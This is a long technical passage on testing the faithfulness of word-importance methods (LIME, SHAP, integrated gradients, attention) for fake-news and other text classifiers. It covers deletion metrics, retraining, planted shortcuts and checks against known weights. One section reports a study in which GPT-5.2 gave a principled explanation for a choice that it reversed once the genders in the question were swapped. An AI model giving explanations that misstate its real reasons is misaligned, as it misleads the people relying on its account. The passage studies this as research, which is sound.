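Deleting almost any words may lower the probability somewhat, so DeYoung and colleagues also ran the tests with random word scores. These are their results for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM, on film reviews and on the claims in FEVER. The agreement columns show how well the scores match the passages that people marked.

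| Scores | Reviews: compr. | Reviews: suff. | Reviews: agreement | FEVER: compr. | FEVER: suff. | FEVER: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

On FEVER, attention does hardly better than random scores. Without the random scores in the last row, a reader could mistake attention's 0.037 for a small but real effect. The results on the film reviews show that the most plausible scores aren't always the most faithful. Attention agrees best with people and LIME worst, but the order is reversed for comprehensiveness.

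LIME has an advantage in these tests, though, because it gets its scores by deleting words. SHAP has the same advantage in a more recent comparison. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto deleted top-scored words from film reviews and from tweets that people had labelled for hate speech. SHAP beat attention on all four transformers and both datasets. A deletion test is a fair way to check a claim about deletion, but it is a less neutral way to compare methods that define "contributed" differently.

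### Two networks on ISOT

Siwek and colleagues applied these metrics to fake-news classifiers, replacing deleted words with padding. They used their convolutional network and an LSTM they trained on the same ISOT articles. Times are in seconds per explanation.

| Network | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AOPC | Deletions to flip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
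| Convolutional | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.74 |
| Convolutional | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.25 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.34 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.45 |
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.69 |

Integrated gradients performs best on every metric for the convolutional network, and SHAP performs best on every metric except time for the LSTM. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for all architectures. They also advise against comparing the numbers across the two networks.

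The set-up may explain part of the ranking. Integrated gradients used an all-padding text as the baseline, so they measured a word's effect against the same padding that the test used to replace deleted words. SHAP's limit of 100 masked variants may have hurt it, because joint scores for whole spans can't rank the words within them. With more variants, SHAP might have done better on the convolutional network.

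#### A gap in the LSTM results

The LSTM figures are hard to reconcile. Deleting all the top words lowers the probability by between 0.007 and 0.086, but the average loss along the deletion path is about 0.44 or more. By the paper's definitions, the words deleted by the end of the path are usually the same k words that comprehensiveness removes, so the last loss on the path should equal the comprehensiveness. For integrated gradients and a path of ten words, an average loss of 0.441 and a final loss of 0.014 mean that the first nine losses average 0.49. The probability would have to drop by about 0.5, stay there for most of the path and recover almost completely when the tenth word is deleted. It seems unlikely that this happened on average with all three methods.

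One possible cause is that losses in one class cancel gains in the other. Siwek and colleagues measure the probability that the article is true, whichever class the network predicts. Suppose deletion lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.45 for a real article and raises it from 0.05 to 0.55 for a fake one. Both predictions flip, but the losses are 0.50 and −0.50, which average 0. DeYoung and colleagues measure the probability of the class the model originally predicted, which would give a loss of 0.50 for both articles.

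The effects of deleting words can also partly cancel out within an article. Siwek and colleagues rank words by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, so the top words can include some that counted against the verdict. Deleting those words makes the network more confident, which offsets some of the drop in confidence from deleting words that supported the verdict.

Cancellation could explain the low comprehensiveness but not the gap, because the formula for AOPC uses the same signed losses, which should cancel there too. A deletion path much longer than k words would explain the gap, but not the convolutional network's AOPC values, which range from 0.53 to 0.65 in the table. Under the formula, the average loss can't exceed the average probability of "true" before any deletion, which is about 0.48 for an accurate classifier and a sample with ISOT's mix of articles (48% real). Either most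 of the sampled articles were real, or the calculation differed from the formula, perhaps by using the probability of the predicted class instead of "true".

The LSTM's sufficiency is also suspiciously uniform, at about 0.50 for all three methods. This would happen if half of the sampled articles were real and the network labeled nearly any text "fake" when it was mostly padding. The probability of the original prediction would then drop by almost 1 for real articles and almost 0 for fake ones, whichever words remained. The metric would measure the network's response to padding and give almost no information about the importance scores.

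Siwek and colleagues don't discuss the gap. They don't say how many articles they tested, what the mix of classes was, what k was, or what value they assign when a verdict never flips. All six flip averages are multiples of 1/60, so the sample was probably 60 articles. If so, the difference between integrated gradients and LIME on the convolutional network is ten deletions in total. They also don't compare the methods with random deletion, so it is unclear whether LIME's 0.007 on the LSTM is better than chance. Integrated gradients did better than LIME and SHAP on the convolutional network when padding replaced the words, and this is the safest result in the table.

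### Five words from Portuguese news

In *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on BERTimbau, a version of BERT for Brazilian Portuguese. For each of two news datasets, Fake.Br (2016 to 2018) and FakeRecogna (2019 to 2021), they trained one classifier on the full texts and one on texts without numbers or stop words, which are very common words such as "de" (of) and "o" (the).

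| Model | Dataset | Stop words | Accuracy | Texts explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FakeRecogna | yes | 99.5% | 37 |
| 2 | FakeRecogna | no | 95.5% | 40 |
| 3 | Fake.Br | yes | 99.1% | 39 |
| 4 | Fake.Br | no | 96.0% | 40 |

The researchers scored the words with LIME and integrated gradients, then deleted the highest-scoring word, the top two, and so on up to the top five. About half of the texts were ones the classifier had labelled confidently. The researchers chose these to include as many wrong labels as right ones where possible, so errors are much more common in this sample than they would be in use.

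Deleting words usually had little effect on a model's confidence. When the words identified by LIME were deleted, Model 3's confidence fell from 0.968 to 0.960. Deleting those identified by integrated gradients left Models 1, 3 and 4 mostly above 0.92 and lowered Model 2 from 0.93 to about 0.90. The exception was Model 1 with LIME, where confidence was 0.97 after three deletions, 0.50 after four, and below 0.50 after five.

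Vicentini and colleagues take this exception as evidence that LIME's explanations are more accurate. But the curve is odd. If it is an average over 37 texts, it should fall gradually, because the decisive word is unlikely to be the fourth one in so many of them. They don't explain the jump, and I would want to see the individual texts before relying on it.

Vicentini and colleagues suggest that the other models are "more holistic" and consider the text as a whole. Deleting words might also hardly change a verdict because the scores picked the wrong words, or because other words in the text provided the same evidence as the deleted ones.

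Vicentini and colleagues did not compare the results with random deletion, the obvious check on the scores. If deleting five random words also produces a drop of about 0.008 for Model 3, LIME's ranking gave no information about that model. Searching for other sets of five words would also help. If deleting another set changes the classification, the text contained decisive words that LIME missed.

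Sufficiency can distinguish redundant cues from a prediction that depends on words throughout the text. Suppose a 100-word article has log-odds of 3.5, a probability of 0.97. In one case, every word contributes equally. In another, the article contains six cues, any one of which produces the full 3.5. Deleting five words in the first case or five cues in the second leaves the probability at 0.97, so deletion alone can't distinguish them. Keeping only five words in the first case gives 0.54, while keeping only one cue in the second gives 0.97.

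The number of words deleted also matters. The fake news texts average 92 words and the real ones 120, so five words are only about 5% of the text. Probabilities close to 1 barely change, so log-odds would have shown better whether the deletions really affected Model 3 as little as they appear to.

Even if the verdict depends on the whole text, the model may not have understood it. When Vicentini and colleagues tested each model on the other dataset, Model 4, which was trained on Fake.Br, fell from 96% accuracy to 52% on FakeRecogna, close to guessing, so little of what it had learned carried over.

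### Shortened texts are unlike the training data

The same experiments show that deleting words can lower a model's accuracy even when the remaining text contains nearly everything a classifier needs. Models 1 and 3, which were trained on full texts, fell to about 50% accuracy on texts without stop words and numbers, while Models 2 and 4, which were trained on such texts, reached 95.5% and 96.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from giving Models 1 and 3 a kind of text they had never seen.

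The main objection to deletion metrics is that a fall in the probability may mean that the deleted words mattered, or only that the remaining text is unlike ordinary text. A high probability when only a few words remain can be just as misleading.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed the second problem by repeatedly deleting the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. For a model that answers questions about a passage, this reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The sufficiency score for "did" is therefore −0.13, which counts as better than 0, the score for no loss of confidence.

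Such cases were common. The questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. In a task where the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, the second shrank to 1.5 words. People did much worse with the reduced text, and their score on the questions fell from 81 to 32. When shown the reduced text beside the same number of randomly chosen words, they preferred the reduced text only about half the time.

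Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach a network to make low-confidence predictions on nonsense. A small sufficiency value therefore doesn't prove that the selected words were the reason for a fake-news classifier's verdict on the full article, because the network may simply give extreme answers to fragments.

#### What exactly is wrong with unfamiliar text

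Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that for one trained model, the probability clearly changed because the tester replaced some words. But while training fixes how a model treats normal text, its response to unfamiliar text depends partly on the random numbers it started from and on other settings that no user has in mind.

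One example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To remove the only word, a tester replaces it with a mask token, so every score compares the model's output for the word with its output for a mask alone. The training data contain no masks, so they don't determine the output for a mask. Readers expect a score to reflect what the model learned about the word, but the score also depends partly on this arbitrary output.

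Hase and colleagues then removed random words from short texts in five ways and compared the remaining accuracy to see how much each method disturbed a model. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the words with mask tokens or blocked attention to them. Deleting the words outright left accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than these methods did, and setting the words' embeddings to zero left it up to 10.5 points lower.

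Filling the gaps with a language model's suggestions was often more than 10 points worse, which is surprising because this method produces the most natural text. But accuracy is an imperfect measure here, since a suggested word can sound natural and still be evidence for the wrong label, as when "terrible" replaces "wonderful".

### Retraining and masked training

#### Remove and retrain

One remedy is to train a new classifier on the shortened texts, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The method is called ROAR (remove and retrain) and comes from image recognition. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

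1. Train a classifier and score the words in every text.
2. Replace the top 10% of the words with mask tokens throughout the dataset.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask another 10% and repeat.

If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than it does with random masking. The fourth step, scoring again after each round, is an addition to the original method, which takes all its scores from the first classifier. The original method fails when several words carry the same information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", from which a retrained classifier can still infer the label. Faithful scores for the first classifier might not have marked "liked" as important, but scoring again with the retrained classifier does.

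Madsen and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same signal. Their recursive version matched the known correct order of removal, and the original did worse. They then compared attention, two simple gradient methods and integrated gradients on eight datasets, using an LSTM and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. None was consistently best, and the results depended on the model and the task. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, which was rarely worth it.

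A strength of this test is its built-in random comparison, but it tests new classifiers rather than the original. If accuracy stays high after masking, the dataset still contains usable cues, but the original classifier may never have used them. The pattern of masks can also reveal the label. If a scoring method tends to mask words near the start of fake articles and near the end of real ones, a retrained classifier can learn to predict the label from the positions of the masks.

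ROAR also takes a lot of compute, because nine levels of masking and five random seeds mean training 45 classifiers for each method and dataset. It measures a method's performance over a whole dataset, so it can't be used to check the highlight on a single article.

#### Training on shortened texts

Hase and colleagues prefer to train one classifier on both complete texts and texts with missing words. In every training batch, they add a copy of each text that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random, with the original label. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On texts with words missing, it rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method made almost no difference.

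Training classifiers on shortened texts changed the metrics a great deal. On FEVER, it lowered LIME's comprehensiveness for BERT classifiers from 34 points to 22. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs can strongly influence the metrics. That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate this influence, because such training should also make a classifier lose less confidence when words are deleted.

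Feng and colleagues had tried nearly the opposite, training their models to be as uncertain as possible about the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed, and the reduced questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average. The two remedies conflict less than they seem to. A network trained on random fragments with their true labels should learn to be confident only when the fragment is informative, while Feng and colleagues had selected their reduced texts because the model was wrongly confident about them.

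A poor scoring method remains poor even when the classifier is better trained. Hase and colleagues allowed each method the same number of passes through the network, typically 1,000, and included a random search that tries random sets of words and keeps the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, and a more directed search did better still. If the goal is to do well on deletion metrics, it makes sense to search for the best words directly. On an ordinary classifier, though, such a search may also find fragments like "did", which score well because the network responds to them strangely.

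#### Models that learn from masks

Some language models process masked text throughout their general training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that learns to restore texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked. According to its developers, the mask therefore comes to represent "no information at this position", so replacing a word with the mask does not create an unfamiliar input.

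Masking words during training should help most when the model does the task it was trained for. A developer who fine-tunes such a model as a fake-news classifier would have to keep masking words during fine-tuning, or the classifier would again learn its labels only from complete texts. Deletion tests also remove the top-scored words together, which random masking rarely does.

All of these remedies require a different training procedure or a new classifier, which is a problem for an auditor who has to judge an existing one. The auditor can still use mask tokens instead of padding, report the results for random deletions of the same size, and treat small differences between methods with suspicion.

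### When a language model names its own reasons

A large language model can return a verdict along with a list of the words that supposedly led to it. The list is usually plausible. A tester can check it like any other highlight, by deleting the listed words, asking for a new verdict in a fresh conversation, and comparing the change with the effect of deleting the same number of other words.

Random words are a weak comparison. A capable model can pick out the words in an article that look suspicious, so its list may beat random words even if the model has no access to how it reached its own verdict. A stricter control would be to have a different model name the words.

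Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a control of this kind, although they tested explanations in prose and not word lists. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, with and without its explanation. The two questions differed in at most two details, and nearly all came from real records, which avoids the problem of unnatural inputs. The measure is

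gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, for instance, the gain is a third of what was possible.

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some self-knowledge that an outside observer lacks.

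Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

The method is harder to apply to fake news because articles rarely come in natural pairs that differ in only one or two details. A tester would have to edit articles to make such pairs, and the edited texts would need the same scrutiny as texts with deleted words.

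## Checking scores against a known answer

A deletion test can't always distinguish a bad score from a classifier that reacts oddly to shortened text. Comparing the scores with the correct ones avoids this problem, but nobody knows the correct scores for most networks, so researchers have often compared scoring methods with one another instead.

### When methods disagree

Lai and colleagues compared the top words from several models and methods on Yelp reviews, sentences from film reviews, and a mixture of genuine TripAdvisor reviews and fake ones by paid writers. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists, so two top-ten lists with three words in common score 3/17, or 0.18. BERT, with words ranked by attention, and a linear support vector machine, with words ranked by weight, had that overlap on Yelp.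 The lists from two support vector machines that differed only in how training penalised large weights scored 0.76, which corresponds to between eight and nine shared words.

Different models may rely on different words. But methods also disagreed about the same model, especially when it was a neural network. They didn't agree much better on the few most important words than on longer lists. On the fake reviews, the support vector machine and an LSTM shared fewer top words when they gave the same label than when they gave different labels.

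*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares word scores for one film-review sentence and one BERT classifier. One gradient method gave the name "Eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names could find evidence for and against that suspicion.

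Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the toy headline, "memo" scores 2 by omission and 1 by Shapley values, and both scores are correct because the methods measure different things. Methods can also agree on scores that don't show what the model uses. In the earlier example of a website's name and "apos", omission and gradient times input both give each a score of 0, although the verdict depended entirely on them.

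Methods that share a calculation can share its errors, so their agreement is a poor reason to trust them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores features inside a language model rather than words. Its two gradient methods agree strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP, but none of the three agrees with the ranking from a probe, a small classifier trained on the same features. Choosing the methods that agree most would favour the two gradient methods, even though they share a calculation.

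### SHAP against the weights of a fake-news classifier

Logistic regression provides a better check than votes because its log-odds are a sum of weights times values, which anyone can read directly. Bašić and colleagues used this to test SHAP on fake news. They drew two samples from NELA-GT-2019, each with 10,000 training articles and equal numbers from reliable and unreliable sources. The same publishers could appear in both the training and test data of one sample, but not of the other. On each sample, they trained a logistic regression using 30,000 n-grams and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT.

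| Model | Accuracy, shared publishers | Accuracy, new publishers | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 74.5% | 9.3 |
| DistilBERT | 91.3% | 75.4% | 15.9 |

DistilBERT's lead of almost 8 points shrinks to less than 1 point on new publishers, where it detects only 65% of the unreliable articles. Bašić and colleagues infer that both models partly learned to recognise publishers, and that DistilBERT did so more. This makes the data useful for testing importance scores, because a faithful method should show what the models learned.

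They then calculated SHAP scores for the logistic regression on every article and ranked the features by the average size of their scores. They compared this ranking with one based on coefficients, which they treat as the "gold standard". The two rankings overlapped most in the top 17 features, where they had ten in common (58.8%). Beyond the top 46, the overlap settled at 35% to 40%.

SHAP's top 50 lacks nearly all the outlet names that rank high by coefficient, including "ap" (7th), "natural news" (9th), "breitbart" (30th) and "cnn" (43rd). It includes "tass", but in 30th place instead of 3rd. Of the 32 features that only SHAP puts in the top 50, 20 are function words, such as "and", "that" and "the", or combinations of them. The word "the" ranks 6,557th by coefficient.

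Bašić and colleagues also noticed that SHAP sometimes listed the same word as the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another. They call this impossible for a logistic regression and conclude that "SHAP might not be a suitable method for textual data".

### What correct SHAP scores would look like

The comparison counts against SHAP only if correct SHAP scores would have produced the same ranking as the coefficients. Bašić and colleagues don't check this, but a short calculation suggests that the rankings would have differed.

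Suppose that SHAP treats the features as independent and stands in for an absent feature with its values in the training texts. Before feature i joins a coalition, it contributes its weight times its average value, w·x̄. Afterwards it contributes w·x. The rise is the same whichever features are already present, so averaging over all coalitions changes nothing, and the Shapley value is

φ = w(x − x̄)

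For a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), and present in a share p of the texts, x̄ equals p. The score is then w(1 − p) where the feature is present and −wp where it is absent. The average size over all texts is

p · |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) · |w|p = 2p(1 − p)|w|

So this average depends on how common the feature is as well as on its weight. Take an invented outlet name with a large weight and a function word with a small one:

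| Feature | Weight | Share of texts | Score if present | Score if absent | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet name | 4 | 1% | 3.96 | −0.04 | 0.079 |
| Function word | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The outlet name is eight times as important as the function word by coefficient, but only a third as important by average SHAP score. The SHAP scores are correct. In an article that contains the outlet name, the name gets a SHAP score of 3.96, which would put it at or near the top of the highlights. Its average is low because 99% of the articles don't contain it.

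The example simplifies, since TF-IDF values aren't just 0 and 1. For values of any kind, the average size of the scores is |w| times the average distance of x from its mean. The formula for present-or-absent features would give "the" an average close to 0 because it appears in nearly every article, but its TF-IDF value varies from article to article. If that value is on average 0.1 away from its mean, and an outlet name has a value of 0.1 in 1% of the articles and 0 elsewhere, then "the" needs only a fiftieth of the name's weight for its scores to have the same average size. A word can therefore rank in the thousands by coefficient and still enter SHAP's top 50.

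The change of sign is also possible. The function word in the table counts towards "fake" where it is present and towards "real" where it is absent. With TF-IDF values, even a word that occurs in both articles can change sign, because w(x − x̄) changes sign when x passes the average. For example, the score for "the" has one sign in an article that uses it unusually rarely and the opposite sign in one that uses it unusually often. This may confuse readers, but it follows from using the average text as the baseline.

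None of this proves that the SHAP scores in the experiment were right. Bašić and colleagues describe versions of SHAP for linear models, trees and deep networks, as well as a sampled version, but don't say which they applied to the logistic regression. Sampling could add a lot of noise with 30,000 features, and explaining probabilities instead of log-odds would also change the scores. Comparing each score with w(x − x̄), article by article, would show whether the scores were right. Until somebody does that, the experiment is evidence against averaging SHAP scores over a whole dataset to look for rare shortcuts, but not much evidence against SHAP itself. Averaging over only the articles that contain each feature would give 3.96 for the outlet name and 0.25 for the function word, which would rank the outlet name higher, as an auditor needs.

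Their observations on DistilBERT are harder to assess because there is no known answer to check them against. In one article, 10 of the top 20 features were punctuation marks. In another, about figure skating, SHAP coloured "skating" as a sign of unreliable news in the headline and of reliable news in the first sentence. Bašić and colleagues doubt that the model treats the word so differently in such similar contexts. But SHAP's usual software for text gives joint scores to spans of words, so a word's colour may partly reflect its neighbours.

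#### Comparisons on single texts

Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, compared contributions within one text. Their logistic regression predicted from admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. For the note they show, SHAP's top features matched the model's true ones, except that SHAP included "coumadin", a drug name, instead of "numbertoken", which stood for any number in the text. LIME's list shared only two features with the true list.

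Even the substitution makes sense if the true contributions are w·x. Most hospital notes presumably contain many numbers, so "numbertoken" would have a high value in this note but also a high average, making w(x − x̄) small. One note is weak evidence, but this is a more direct test of SHAP's scores than comparing them with coefficients.

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison on 20 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*. They also distinguish a feature's coefficient from its contribution. In their small example, two features both have a weight of 0.422, but for an input that contains only one of them, the contributions are 0.422 and 0. They used the contribution w·x, a feature's weight times its value, as the right answer. The accuracy of LIME and SHAP varied widely between datasets, and the rank correlation with the right answer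 was sometimes negative. LIME did best when they measured the distance between its scores and the right answer. When they compared only the order of the features, the best method was a third one that replaces one feature at a time with values from other examples.

They also found that preprocessing had a large effect on the results for logistic regression. This may be partly because the answer they treated as correct differs from a correct SHAP score by w·x̄, and this difference disappears if preprocessing shifts every feature to an average of 0. So a benchmark with a known answer can still give a low score to a method that correctly computes a different quantity.

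### Overlapping n-grams share a coefficient

The ranking by coefficient has a weakness of its own in models that use n-grams. "Cnsnews" ranks 23rd in the logistic regression of Bašić and colleagues and "cnsnews com" ranks 24th. If "com" follows the name every time, the two features have the same value x in every article, and together they add

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

to the log-odds. The predictions depend only on the sum of the weights, so the data can't determine how to divide it. Training usually adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and this decides the matter. If the total has to be 4, two weights of 2 cost 2² + 2² = 8, while weights of 4 and 0 cost 16. The penalty therefore favours an equal split, which fits the neighbouring ranks. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights would cost 4 either way and leave the split to the software.

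Splitting a phrase's effect among its features lowers each weight more when the phrase is longer. A three-word phrase whose words never occur elsewhere produces six features: three unigrams, two bigrams and a trigram. If all six have the same value and the phrase adds 6 to the log-odds for each unit of that value, an equal split gives each feature a weight of 1. All six could then rank below a single word with a weight of 1.5, although the phrase has four times the effect at the same value. "Tass" appears in the top 50 as "tass", "com tass" and "tass the", so its unigram weight probably understates how much the agency's name affects the model's output.

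SHAP splits the effect the same way, because it scores each n-gram using that n-gram's own weight. To find out how much the classifier relies on a publisher's name, an auditor should add up the contributions of all the n-grams that contain it. Ranking them separately can make one large effect look like many small ones.

### Planting a shortcut

Few people who want to explain BERT would settle for logistic regression. A tester can get a partly known answer for a neural network by planting a shortcut in its training data. As Sarpong and Commey point out, this gives a controlled standard of what the model relies on, which passages marked by people cannot. Bastings and colleagues do it in these steps:

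1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single invented word that determines the label.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the shortcut at random positions and set each label as the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the original training data, which grows by 20%.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first should be right almost every time and the second should do no better than chance.
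5. Score the words of these texts and count how often the planted ones come out on top.

The fourth step justifies calling the planted words the right answer. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the texts with shortcuts, while the other models scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

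Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single word determines the label. In the "context" type, an invented word determines the label only if another special word is in the text. In the "order" type, two invented words appear in the text and the first one determines the label. The researchers also put single words from these pairs into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't rely on one word alone.

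Their main measure is precision, the share of the planted words among the top k, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. For a pair, 0.5 typically means that the method found one word and missed the other. These are the results on film reviews of about 200 words:

| Model | Method | One word | Context | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
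| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Gradient length scores a word by squaring the gradients for all the numbers in its embedding, adding them up and taking the square root. Some researchers have dismissed it because the score is never negative and so can't show which class a word supports. But on BERT it found both types of word pair more reliably than any other method, on these reviews and on two other datasets, and for single words it came within 0.01 of the best score. On the LSTM it usually found only one word of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each of its layers adds to the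 previous result instead of replacing it, but they don't test this.

#### Settings matter as much as methods

Some small choices in how scores are computed changed the results a lot. Averaging the values in a word's gradient vector, instead of taking the vector's length, lets positive and negative values cancel, and precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. For BERT on short film-review sentences with an ordered pair, integrated gradients scored 0.71 with mask tokens as the baseline and 0.14 with padding. Raising the number of points along the integration path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

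LIME did better with 1,000 altered copies than with 100, especially on longer texts, but increasing the number to 3,000 helped little. It mostly did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the data used to train BERT on the task contained the unknown-word token but not the mask token. This fits what the deletion tests suggested about unfamiliar text.

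So the claim that "integrated gradients works on BERT" is too vague to test. The ranking in the table also comes from only one training run per model. The planted words were new to the vocabulary and predicted the label perfectly, whereas real cues in fake news are ordinary words that usually predict it, and several of them often carry the same information.

#### Weaker and more natural shortcuts

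Later experiments used more realistic shortcuts. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varies how strongly planted words predict the rating of a Yelp review. In a sample of 100 reviews, the average SHAP scores of those words in BERT shrank as the shortcut weakened, as faithful scores should.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in the film reviews they used to train GPT-2, an early language model, as a classifier. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. With a planted name in just 0.3% of the training reviews, swapping in the actor from the opposite class lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Even when a name matched its class only 80% of the time and appeared in 0.1% of the reviews, the swap lowered accuracy by 4 points. A publisher's name could easily be that common in a news dataset.

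They traced the effect to a few attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights within a layer) and built a scoring method on this finding. For each head with a large effect on the label, the method multiplies a word's attention weight by the log-odds the head would add if all its attention were on that word. The word's score is the sum of these products over those heads. The same calculation, αᵢ(θ · hᵢ), gave the exact contributions in the simple attention network, but in GPT-2 it covers only part of the computation from the words to the verdict.

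To compare methods, Eshuijs and colleagues scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the name of the actor who signalled a negative review and once with a random actor's name, and checked how well the scores separated the two names. Their method and LIME did about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. Their method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It also needs only one run, while LIME used 3,000.

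They then switched off the heads they had identified, and the damage from the misleading actors fell from 30 points to 6. This is good evidence that those heads carried the shortcut, because this test doesn't depend on word scores. However, the method has a known weakness. When GPT-2 processes a sentence properly, it may gather the evidence at the final full stop, and the full stop would then get the credit.

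Results from one type of network still don't transfer safely to another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares methods on several families of language models and finds that the quality of the explanations differs between families, but doesn't establish why. Its correct answers come from an automatic grammar parser, so a faithful method could score badly if the model solved the task in another way. Planting a shortcut avoids having to assume how the model solves the task, but only for the planted words. To audit a fake-news classifier, it makes sense to plant an invented outlet name in a copy of the training data, retrain the same kind of model, and keep the method and settings that identify the name.

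### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether the scores can answer certain questions at all. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

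Two invented classifiers use only the number of exclamation marks in an article. Classifier A adds 0.4 to the log-odds for each one. Classifier B adds 1 for each of the first three and subtracts 0.5 for each one after that. Both give an article with five exclamation marks log-odds of 2. If the baseline is an article with no exclamation marks, any complete method must give the feature a score of 2 in both cases. But a sixth exclamation mark would raise A's log-odds to 2.4 and lower B's to 1.5, so a user can't tell from the score whether adding one would raise or lower the log-odds.

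The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user has to decide from the scores which of two ways a model behaves near a given input, for example whether its output rises or falls with a feature. The user's probability of being right has a minimum over all models that behave the first way, and another over all models that behave the second way. For complete and linear methods, these two minimums add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

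The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within a range around its actual value, which means it is continuous or takes more than a few values, and the baseline must put some weight outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour inside the range with bends outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition but linear models don't, so the theorem doesn't apply to SHAP scores for a logistic regression.

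A word that is either present or absent doesn't meet the first assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the question of what happens when someone deletes it. A similar ambiguity arises all the same once words interact. Compare these two classifiers, where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if a website's name and "apos" are present:

f = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

g = 3(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)

If both traces are present, both classifiers give log-odds of 3, and each trace has a Shapley value of 1.5 in either classifier. Deleting the name lowers f by 1.5 but leaves g unchanged. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which classifier they describe.

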